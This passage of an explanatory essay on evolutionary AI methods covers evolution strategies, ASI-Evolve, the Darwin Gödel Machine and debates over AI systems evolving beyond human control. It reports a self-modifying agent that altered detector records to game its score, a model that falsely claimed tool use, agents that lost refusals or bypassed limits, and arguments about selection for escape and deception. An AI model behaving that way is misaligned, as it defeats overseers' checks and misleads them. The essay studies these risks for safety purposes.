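| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods evaluated the same number of training examples. The researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolutionary run, so the tuning did not favour evolution.

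Thirty trials were enough, which is surprising given how noisy the estimate is. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few independent directions in a language model may matter for a new task. Most of the random movement would then do little harm, and the small useful part would add up over many steps. They have not confirmed this explanation.

In a second experiment, they rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. Under GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Under the evolution strategy, it produced no such nonsense, even without the penalty. The researchers think this is because evolution favours weights whose neighbours also score well, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights would not spread. But this was one task with one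 model, and some tricks work across a wide range of weights. An evolution strategy also produced the Doom player that exploited a flaw in its simulated game.

Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. Storing separate noise for every weight in every copy takes too much memory and time, so EGGROLL builds the noise for each table of weights by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and columns contains almost 17 million weights, but its noise needs only 8,192 random numbers. For large populations of models with billions of weights, this made training about a hundred times faster than with earlier evolution strategies.

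With the same hardware and training time, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35 per cent accuracy on Countdown using EGGROLL and 23 per cent using GRPO. The team also used EGGROLL to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights on 32 graphics processors for 12 hours. Its accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 set and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 set. On HMMT, another competition, it rose only from 11 to 13 per cent. The team did not compare the two methods directly at this size because GRPO would not fit in memory.

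Most of these tests used RWKV, a type of language model that needs little memory for each text it processes, which leaves room for more altered copies. On Qwen models, which use the more common Transformer design, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO. Evolution strategies therefore look like a serious alternative for fine-tuning, but the large lead that Qiu and colleagues found may not be typical.

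Training a language model from scratch takes much more computation. Sarkar and colleagues evolved a small one from random weights, using up to 1,048,576 altered copies at each step. Its final error was slightly lower than that of a Transformer they trained with gradient descent on the same amount of text per step (3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58), but evolution used about 180 times as many processor-hours. The result doesn't show that evolution learns more from the same text, because the two networks had different designs and the Transformer was trained with a basic form of gradient descent. A population of two, which other researchers have used successfully for fine-tuning, did much worse.

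People might still accept the extra computation evolution requires when gradient descent is difficult to use. The small model in this experiment used only whole numbers for its weights and calculations, and these change in jumps, so they have no slopes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes another case, a training goal that compares a model's answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows the answer. Standard training handles the two as independent inputs and can't compute a gradient across them, but an evolution strategy needs only a score for the pair.

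### Evolving parts of an AI system

Developers can also use evolution to design parts of an AI system and train its weights with gradient descent. The evolved part may be a network's architecture, a rule for training it or a method for preparing its data.

Evolution can also combine existing networks. Akiba, Shing and colleagues, in *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (2025), evolved the proportions for mixing the weights of several language models. One search merged a Japanese model with models trained for mathematics, and the merged model solved mathematics problems in Japanese better than any of the originals. Gradient descent had already produced the weights, so the search had to find only a small set of mixing proportions.

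*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied language-model-driven evolution to three parts of AI development. In each round, a language model reads notes on human research and earlier attempts, then writes a new program. The software runs an experiment with the program, and an analysis step turns the results into advice for later rounds.

The first search looked for new forms of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. The computation standard attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, and the team wanted designs that avoid this. Over 1,773 rounds, the system found 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, a human design, in a second stage of testing. The team then tested five of them in larger models. The best averaged 52.0 per cent across 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in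 the comparison. The gain is modest, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the new designs may run slower than carefully engineered ones.

The second search evolved instructions for cleaning training text. A model with three billion weights averaged 44.1 per cent across 18 benchmarks when trained on the cleaned text, compared with 40.2 per cent when trained on the original text and 42.4 per cent when trained on the best of the other human-made collections.

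In the third search, the system evolved changes to GRPO. One successful version scores each answer by comparing it with every other answer in its group, instead of with the group's average. The best algorithm raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 20 to 31.7 per cent. That set has only 30 problems, so the average gain was three or four problems.

People contributed a great deal to these results. For the attention search, they supplied about 150 notes from 100 research papers. Xu and colleagues traced 52 per cent of all the designs to these notes and 38 per cent to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed 10 per cent as new. Of the 105 successful designs, they classed only 7 per cent as new. According to New Atlas, lead researcher Xu Weixian told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the team does not pursue "blind evolution", because people always propose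 the initial purpose and core ideas.

Searching for one part also takes far less computation than rerunning evolution. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. The first-stage models in the attention search had about 20 million weights and trained on a billion tokens, so each needed about 10¹⁷ operations. The table compares the whole first stage with the other figures in this section. It leaves out the computation used by the language model that wrote the designs.

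| Computation | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| All first-stage training in the attention search | 2×10²⁰ |
| One final test of a design, with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens | 8×10²⁰ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ |
| Rerunning evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ |

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed combining such searches into an "AI-generating algorithm". It would search for architectures and learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which AI systems learn. Clune contrasted this with the manual route to general AI, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to work out how to fit them together.

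Using an outer search to produce systems that learn for themselves resembles biological evolution more closely than using an evolution strategy does. The outer search could be evolutionary, but it would not have to be.

ASI-Evolve also searches for architectures and learning algorithms, but it does so in separate projects, with goals and tests that people chose, and it doesn't generate a growing range of environments. Coding agents that rewrite themselves come closer in another respect, because they modify the same system that makes the changes.

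Any search of this kind has to train a learner before scoring a candidate. If each of ASI-Evolve's 1,773 rounds had involved a training run as large as Grok 4's, the search would have used about 9×10²⁹ operations. That is still far below Cotra's estimate, but about 1,800 times the largest known training run. Developers therefore test most candidates only on small models, as Lion's developers did, but they can then miss a design whose advantages appear only in a large model.

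## Who is in control when AI systems themselves evolve?

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, helped develop it. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

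### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Each agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code, which gives the model tools and organises its work. Only the code evolves. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The software then repeats these steps:

1. Choose: it picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Propose: a language model reads a record of the parent's work, such as its log of a failed task, and suggests a general improvement.
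3. Edit: the parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. Test: the new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. Store: the software adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a later analysis of the project's logs, gives the rule for choosing parents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to σ(10(s−0.5))/(1+c), where s is the share of tasks it solves, c is its number of children, and σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)). An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the software is about equally likely to choose either one.

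The first agent solved 20 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search. It rose less on the full benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, as is usual when agents are also tested on tasks that weren't used to select them.

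The evolved agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best. These changes also improved results with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

An agent could change how it would edit its descendants, but the surrounding software determined which agents reproduced. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, wrote the selection rule and kept the underlying language models fixed. They also set time limits and ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

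### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate run, the team tried to evolve agents that would stop the language model from making false reports about its tool use. The model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and made up the result. For example, it might report that a program had passed its tests when it had not run them. The team scored agents on how well they prevented this, with a maximum score of 2.

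One agent reached the maximum score after only two changes in its line of descent, but without solving the problem. It had altered the records that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the false reports went undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 without gaming the test.

The archive records every agent's parent and the changes between them, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to a single edit. This record is very useful for investigating a suspicious score, but people still have to suspect the score and check the record. The team had already hidden the detector's code from the agents, and reports that gaming was more frequent when agents could see it.

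### Agents that change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at writing code may also get better at rewriting itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent do this, so in *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements.

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
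|---|---|---|
| Underlying language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Agent's tools and way of working | Evolves | Evolves |
| Procedure for proposing improvements | Fixed | Evolves |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

On coding, the new system did about as well as the old one. It also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. It was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for an existing system designed by people. The first agent had scored zero on this task, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use the right one.

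The team then tested whether the agents had learned anything general about making improvements. They froze the improvement procedures of agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, then used them to produce agents for grading mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the best new agents typically agreed with expert graders 63 per cent of the time, while the original improvement procedure typically produced agents that scored zero. Transferring only the evolved improvement procedure gave 62 per cent, and transferring only the part that solves tasks gave 10 per cent.

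The evolved procedures included useful steps, such as recording scores across generations and keeping notes on what had worked. But this is not evidence of runaway improvement. When the agents could keep changing their improvement procedures for 200 rounds, those with a head start from earlier runs reached 64 per cent and those without one reached 61 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

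People controlled the tests and, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen. In preliminary experiments, the system could also improve the rule for choosing parents, and the team suggests letting future agents change how the software evaluates them. That would remove an important safeguard, as shown by Eiben and colleagues' example of candidates that adjust their own penalties. The team acknowledges that keeping these parts fixed makes the system safer.

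*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, not just the agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, which leaves people less opportunity to test a finished version before it goes into use.

### When agents lose their safeguards

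Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But its main coding benchmark measured whether an agent could write code, not whether it would refuse to write harmful code, so becoming less cautious would not have lowered an agent's score.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) investigated whether agents that change themselves become less safe. They call this loss of safety "misevolution", and use "evolution" for any process in which an agent changes in response to its own experience, with or without a population. They studied changes to four parts of an agent: the language model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (how it divides and orders its work). To measure safety, they gave agents harmful requests or put them in risky situations, and recorded how often the agents refused or otherwise behaved safely.

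The largest reported fall in refusals came from a change in memory alone. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. When researchers then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests without these notes, but only 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, the agent apparently neither refused nor succeeded.

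This effect is surprisingly large for notes about fixing software, although it comes from one model and one set of notes. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes would restore the original agent. People can undo a change to the weights too, but only if they have kept the earlier version.

Misleading memories also affected other leading models. The researchers wrote 40 short histories in which certain actions had earned good feedback, then gave each model a new case where the same action would be wrong. Models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the action in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the experiment does not measure how often an agent would build up such a misleading record on its own.

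Safety also declined when models trained themselves on tasks they had generated. This happened with several Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps during a 200-step run and found that it declined gradually. In another test, a computer-using agent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

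Agents also created and reused tools with possible security weaknesses in more than 76 per cent of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside sources nearly 93 per cent of the time. Shao and colleagues report problems with evolving workflows as well.

Most of these experiments did not involve evolutionary programming. The self-trained models learned by gradient descent, and the coding agent accumulated notes. The results are therefore a warning about any system that keeps changing after people have checked it, and they give developers no special reason to avoid evolutionary programming.

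However, selection can make such a problem last. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) compare two imaginary coding agents that both ignore a limit on what they may do. One keeps no record of how it did this. The other saves the method as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses the skill again, and a later model trained on its work may learn the same habit. Removing the saved skill may then not be enough, because the habit has already spread to other parts of the system.

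Gong and colleagues suggest checking safety when the software selects which changes to keep, so that an unsafe change isn't kept just because it scores well. They also describe later work on memory. TAME examines how memories become unsafe in response to feedback, and EAL-Bench links false memories of having permission to unauthorised actions. MemTX, a possible remedy, records where each memory came from and separates storing a claim from accepting it as true. This should make it easier to find and repair whatever a bad memory has affected.

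### Breeding and open competition

The systems described so far evolve inside experiments that people set up. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would also act on AI systems outside experiments. As companies compete, they copy and modify their successful systems and abandon others. Hendrycks expected this process to favour AI systems with drives to preserve themselves, dominate and acquire resources.

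In their response, *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, since systems vary, pass on their features and differ in success. But they argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. According to their abstract, which appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), people can select AI systems for docility and obedience, as breeders did with domestic animals, so even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish machines.

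In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry defines domestication as control over reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated because many choose their own mates, while AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to copy. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

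In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They wrote about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

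Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, was a small, safely contained ecosystem of programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, without a person scoring them. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then parasites of those parasites. None of these programs was intelligent. Müller and colleagues also point to the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of far more intelligent animals. They therefore think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence.

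Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* also predicts that AI will evolve much faster than animals do. Bacteria can acquire resistance to an antibiotic by copying genes from other species instead of waiting for the right mutation. *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model might similarly work out what abilities it needed to survive and copy itself, then find code that provided them. No one has observed this in an evolving population of AI systems.

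Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls it breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right about the current system. If agents could change the rule for choosing parents, as in the preliminary hyperagent experiments, they would take over part of the breeder's job, although people would still control the tests and the sandbox.

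### Does imperfect control select for escape?

Müller and colleagues' strongest argument is about AI systems that can already copy themselves. According to the summary in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape control. Antibiotics had this effect on bacteria, and pesticides had it on insects.

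Repeatedly deleting copies of a program can quickly leave mostly those that are hard to delete. Suppose a program has a million copies, 100 of which happen to be harder to delete. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. After three clean-ups, the resistant copies make up about 93 per cent of those left, up from 0.01 per cent at the start.

But only about 14 copies are left at that point. If people decide what to copy, the survivors have no offspring, and a few more clean-ups will probably remove them. If the survivors can copy themselves, they may rebuild the population, and nearly all the new copies will be resistant. Even then, the resistant copies will tend to die out if their number less than doubles between clean-ups. So imperfect control can succeed if it removes copies faster than they reproduce, as it did with smallpox, the only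 human infectious disease that people have eradicated. But a slow clean-up leaves time for variants to appear that are even more resistant.

Müller and colleagues conclude that the reproduction of AI systems must remain under absolute, central human control. That would prevent the problem but is a very demanding standard. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably escape human control eventually, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which domesticated AI systems would help people hunt down the others.

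Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely wipe out their prey. He acknowledges that humans are an important exception, having driven several species of large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have AI systems on their side. This is reassuring only if people can rely on those systems and the systems are at least roughly as capable as the ones they are fighting. Computer viruses are also an imperfect comparison, because programmers have to write most new ones.

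### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Animal breeders mostly selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect people's ability to control the animals. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues worry that this will close the gap in intelligence that makes human control possible, and that more intelligent systems will be better at deceiving people.

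Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks intelligence doesn't automatically bring a desire for dominance, which would have to come from programmers or from many generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that ability in one narrow task can grow safely. It is weaker evidence about agents that write code and use tools, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

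The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model. Companies may select for obedience, but later users may prefer versions that attract attention or help with attacks. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like an ecosystem than animal breeding.

Boudry replies that animal breeding was never centralised either. Thousands of people bred dogs for different purposes, which made it less likely that all dogs would develop in the same direction. Users who select an AI system for harmful purposes may do serious damage, but they are still choosing what to copy. This reply defends his definition of domestication, but it doesn't answer the practical concern. If thousands of people can each copy a system, people may make every decision even though nobody can stop the process as a whole.

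### Can people breed what they don't understand?

Boudry made a shorter version of his case in a commentary published in PNAS in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. They call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after phenotype, the biological term for an organism's observable traits. Such evaluation may miss a catastrophic failure that happens very rarely.

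Ruling out rare failures takes many tests, which supports this concern. People would need about three million random tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses. A system with a failure rate just below that limit could still fail almost 1,000 times in a billion uses.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that people will probably have to judge AI systems this way and that doing so carries some risk. But he points out that breeders always worked like this, selecting dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years while knowing nothing about genes.

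His example shows that people can shape a population without understanding how its members work, but not that this is safe enough for advanced AI. A breeder who misses a dangerous trait in one dog puts a limited number of people at risk, while developers who miss one in an AI system may run identical copies of it in millions of places. Breeders could also watch how animals behaved over many generations before relying on them.

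Deception makes a system's behaviour an even less reliable guide. Müller and colleagues argue that a system able to deceive people could gain influence over them and expand its abilities. Boudry thinks current language models only appear deceptive, because they have learned to continue stories in which people deceive one another. He adds that companies retrain models that behave this way, so selection should work against deception. But companies can respond only to deception that people detect. Whether a model has a selfish motive also matters less for testing than whether it behaves the same way in tests and in use.

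Müller and colleagues argue that the threat could be close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. Evolution requires copying, but it also requires inherited differences that affect how many copies survive.

### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that who controls copying is crucial. If people decide which systems to copy, they can favour obedience and abandon a line that turns out badly. If the systems copy themselves in an open environment, selection favours whatever helps them spread, whether or not anyone wants it. Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but rejects their general appeal to the precautionary principle. He argues that excessive caution can also do harm. In his account, caution about nuclear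 power led to early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and opposition to a genetically modified rice led to blindness and stunted growth.

A ban would need a test for deciding which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its code, memories or other features persist from one version to the next.
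- It has a way to produce variations.
- Something, such as a benchmark or success in the market, favours some versions over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but human-written software controls which agents reproduce, and the sandbox restricts what they can reach. Rana and Singh would require such restrictions before powerful agents are released. Developers would have to keep records of each system's ancestry, prevent it from deploying itself or acquiring cloud computers without supervision, and test in advance that they can shut it down.

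## Does limited control keep developers from using evolution?

Rana and Singh want rules that would make developers keep control of evolving systems. Such rules would matter less if developers already avoided evolution because they control its results so weakly. The argument that they will avoid it has four steps:

1. People have only weak control over what evolution produces.
2. Developers of advanced AI want strong control over their systems.
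3. Other methods give them more control.
4. Developers will therefore avoid evolution.

The first premise is true of Thompson's circuit but much less true of Lion, which people can read and edit. The other two need more examination. Even if all three are true, the conclusion follows only if developers care more about control than about cost, speed and performance.

### Regehr's objection to evolved patches

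In his blog post *Should Software Evolve?*, the computer scientist John Regehr gave a practical reason to refuse some evolved code. He was responding to a 2009 paper on repairing programs by genetic programming, an early account of the method behind GenProg. The method reminded him of students who run the tests, change their program more or less at random, and repeat until the tests pass or time runs out. At best, he wrote, they end up with a program that is fragile, full of needless special cases, and wrong on inputs outside the tests.

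Regehr concluded that people may evolve software that they can check from the outside, but not program logic that developers have to understand, analyse and maintain. He had first considered allowing evolution only for non-critical software, but rejected that rule because people can safely evolve the valve timings in a car engine, while some unimportant programs should never be evolved.

An operating system, for example, has a policy for loading data before a program asks for it. A bad policy slows the computer down but doesn't break it, so Regehr was happy for such policies to evolve. He took the same view of the order of steps in a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. But he ruled out evolving repairs to a compiler's logic. A fix for any serious compiler bug is closely tied to the existing logic, so the maintainers have to understand the fix. He offered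 to send researchers his bug reports, and to apologise publicly if they got just five evolved patches accepted into GCC or LLVM, two widely used compilers.

Acceptance by maintainers is a stricter test than passing test cases. GenProg's record suggests that Regehr was right to ask for it. Most of the patches that passed the tests just removed functionality, and a maintainer reading the change would have had a good chance of noticing that.

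In the comments, one reader observed that testing works well for an engine because the inputs follow a stable pattern, whereas security software faces attackers who look for inputs that it handles badly. If a program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the fault 99.9 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds the input can use it repeatedly. Another reader suggested that the trouble with evolution might simply be that it takes too long, especially when people have to check every candidate. Regehr agreed that evolution suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify.

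Regehr's objection therefore covers only some software, and part of it has weakened. Language models write code that looks much more like a programmer's than GenProg's patches did. Developers also accept a lot of code that no person wrote. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But people still have to maintain those systems, so a patch that passes every test but confuses its readers remains a problem.

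Xu Weixian said that the ASI-Evolve team does not pursue "blind evolution", which also seems to support the argument. In the same interview, quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, he described the system as an efficient collaborator that lets people spend their time defining problems instead of solving them. His team wanted control over the purpose and the main ideas, and used evolution for the rest.

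### Why Google chose an evolved scheduler

At Google, the wish for control was a reason to use evolution. Software in the company's data centres assigns jobs to machines, each with limited processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, no further job can use what is left of the other. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that ranks machines for each job.

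The evolved rule fits in seven lines of code. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is then

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and higher scores are better. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The other two favour machines on which the job would use similar shares of both resources, because m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal. These are the scores of three machines for a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory:

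| Free capacity | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cores, 80 gigabytes | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 4 cores, 16 gigabytes | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 cores, 80 gigabytes | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

The last machine has more free memory than the second but scores much lower. After taking the job, it would have 2 cores and 72 gigabytes of memory left, and much of that memory would probably be unusable once other jobs had taken the cores.

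Engineers can also work out from the formula what the rule will do in cases they haven't tried. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, for instance, the machine ranks below every machine with equal shares, even one that the job would fill completely. They can see too that the formula divides by zero if a job asks for no memory or no processor capacity, so other software has to deal with such jobs.

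Google's team evolved the rule in a simulator that used past workloads, then tested it on recent data that had not been used in the search. After the company introduced the rule in all its data centres, measurements confirmed the simulated results. On average, the rule recovers otherwise stranded capacity equal to 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

The alternative was deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to assign the jobs. Novikov and colleagues say that Google preferred the evolved code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Three of these five reasons concern control, because they are about understanding the code, correcting it and knowing what it will do.

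This is one case, and it comes from the company that sells AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much worse the neural network performed, so we can't tell how much performance Google would have given up for readable code. The risk was also limited, because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. Regehr would probably have allowed this use, which closely resembles his operating system example.

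Google has also evolved designs that its engineers do have to understand. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for the company's AI chips and proposed a simple change to remove them. It wrote the change in Verilog, a language hardware engineers already use, and the chip's designers checked that it was correct. Novikov and colleagues argue that using a familiar language builds trust and makes adoption easier. The change mattered little, because other design software found the same saving independently.

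Google used heavier checking for a more obscure piece of code. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code, which people don't normally edit, and sped up an attention program by 32 per cent. The software compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

Other companies can now buy the same kind of search. According to Beyer, customers provide an existing algorithm and their goals, and AlphaEvolve returns code that people can read. Beyer names the chemical company BASF and the software companies JetBrains and Kinaxis among the early users. Customers have to express their goals as a function that software can compute, which excludes tasks that need experiments by hand.

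These customers are therefore using evolution where they can specify what they want relatively easily. Their purchases show that weak control doesn't make companies avoid evolution altogether. The purchases are poor evidence of whether it would deter developers of a general-purpose AI system, because nobody knows how to write a function that scores good behaviour in every situation such a system might encounter.

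### Is the problem evolution or neural networks?

Google was choosing between two kinds of product, source code and a neural network, and also between two search methods. The argument against evolution doesn't distinguish between these choices. The table separates them, using the four parts of control set out at the start. The ratings are rough and assume fairly short programs and large networks.

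| Product | Specify | Predict | Understand | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | High: people write every instruction, though they may misjudge what is needed | High: people can trace what the code will do, though bugs still surprise them | High: programmers divide the code into parts that others can follow | High: people can change one line and check what depends on it |
| Evolved source code | Medium: the score covers only what people thought to test, but they can fix the surrounding code | Medium: people can't tell which program will win, but can trace or test the winner | Medium: people can simplify a short program, but a long one may be tangled | Medium: people can edit it directly, but safely only if they understand it |
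| Evolved network weights | Low: each trial returns only a score, which may leave out much of what people want | Low: tests say little about unfamiliar inputs | Low: no single weight corresponds to a rule that people can read | Low: people usually have to run more training, which may change other behaviour |
| Gradient-trained network | Low to medium: examples give detailed feedback, but only on the chosen measure | Low: tests say little about unfamiliar inputs | Low: the weights are just as hard to read, though tools for studying standard designs help a little | Low to medium: people can train on corrective examples, with possible side effects |

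Control differs most between code and neural networks. A developer who cares about control has good reason to prefer a short evolved program to a neural network, whether evolution or another method set its weights.

Hand-written code gives more control than either learning or evolution, but it isn't an option for every task. Nobody knows how to write a modern language model by hand, so developers who want one have to accept billions of weights that no person chose. Chalmers's point about indirect influence on the final state applied to learning as well as to evolution.

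For networks, the choice is between gradient descent and evolution. Gradient descent has some advantages in control. People can show a network examples of the behaviour they want, and each example changes every weight in a known direction. Developers also have much more experience with gradient descent.

But these are differences of degree. Using reinforcement learning did not help developers specify what they wanted from the CoastRunners boat-racing agent. Weak control alone did not stop developers from later building their most advanced systems from gradient-trained networks, even though they could not read the weights or guarantee what the systems would do.

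Developers may have cared about control and still chosen gradient descent, because it needed far less computation for large networks and no method that gave strong control could produce comparable systems. Google's choice of scheduler is better evidence of what developers prefer, because the company had two workable options and one was easier to control.

### How competition affects the choice

Developers of advanced AI say they want control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. All three can delay a product or make it more expensive.

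Chalmers expected competition to work against such precautions. He reasoned that constraints on AI design might slow progress or reduce its effects, so financial, intellectual or military rivalry could lead developers to ignore them. Yudkowsky had called for AI with provably harmless goals. Chalmers regarded this as an ideal to aim for, but thought it optimistic to expect the first human-level AI to come from such a heavily constrained approach.

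Some evidence supports what he said about the pressure. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that companies are pressing ahead with more advanced models while the models do more work on their own and reveal less of their reasoning. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the news agency that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that the reasons for their actions are getting harder to understand. Her institute campaigns for regulation, but Amodei also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

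He thinks competition can also improve safety. He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits who care about the practice, and rival companies then become more interested in it. He acknowledges that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

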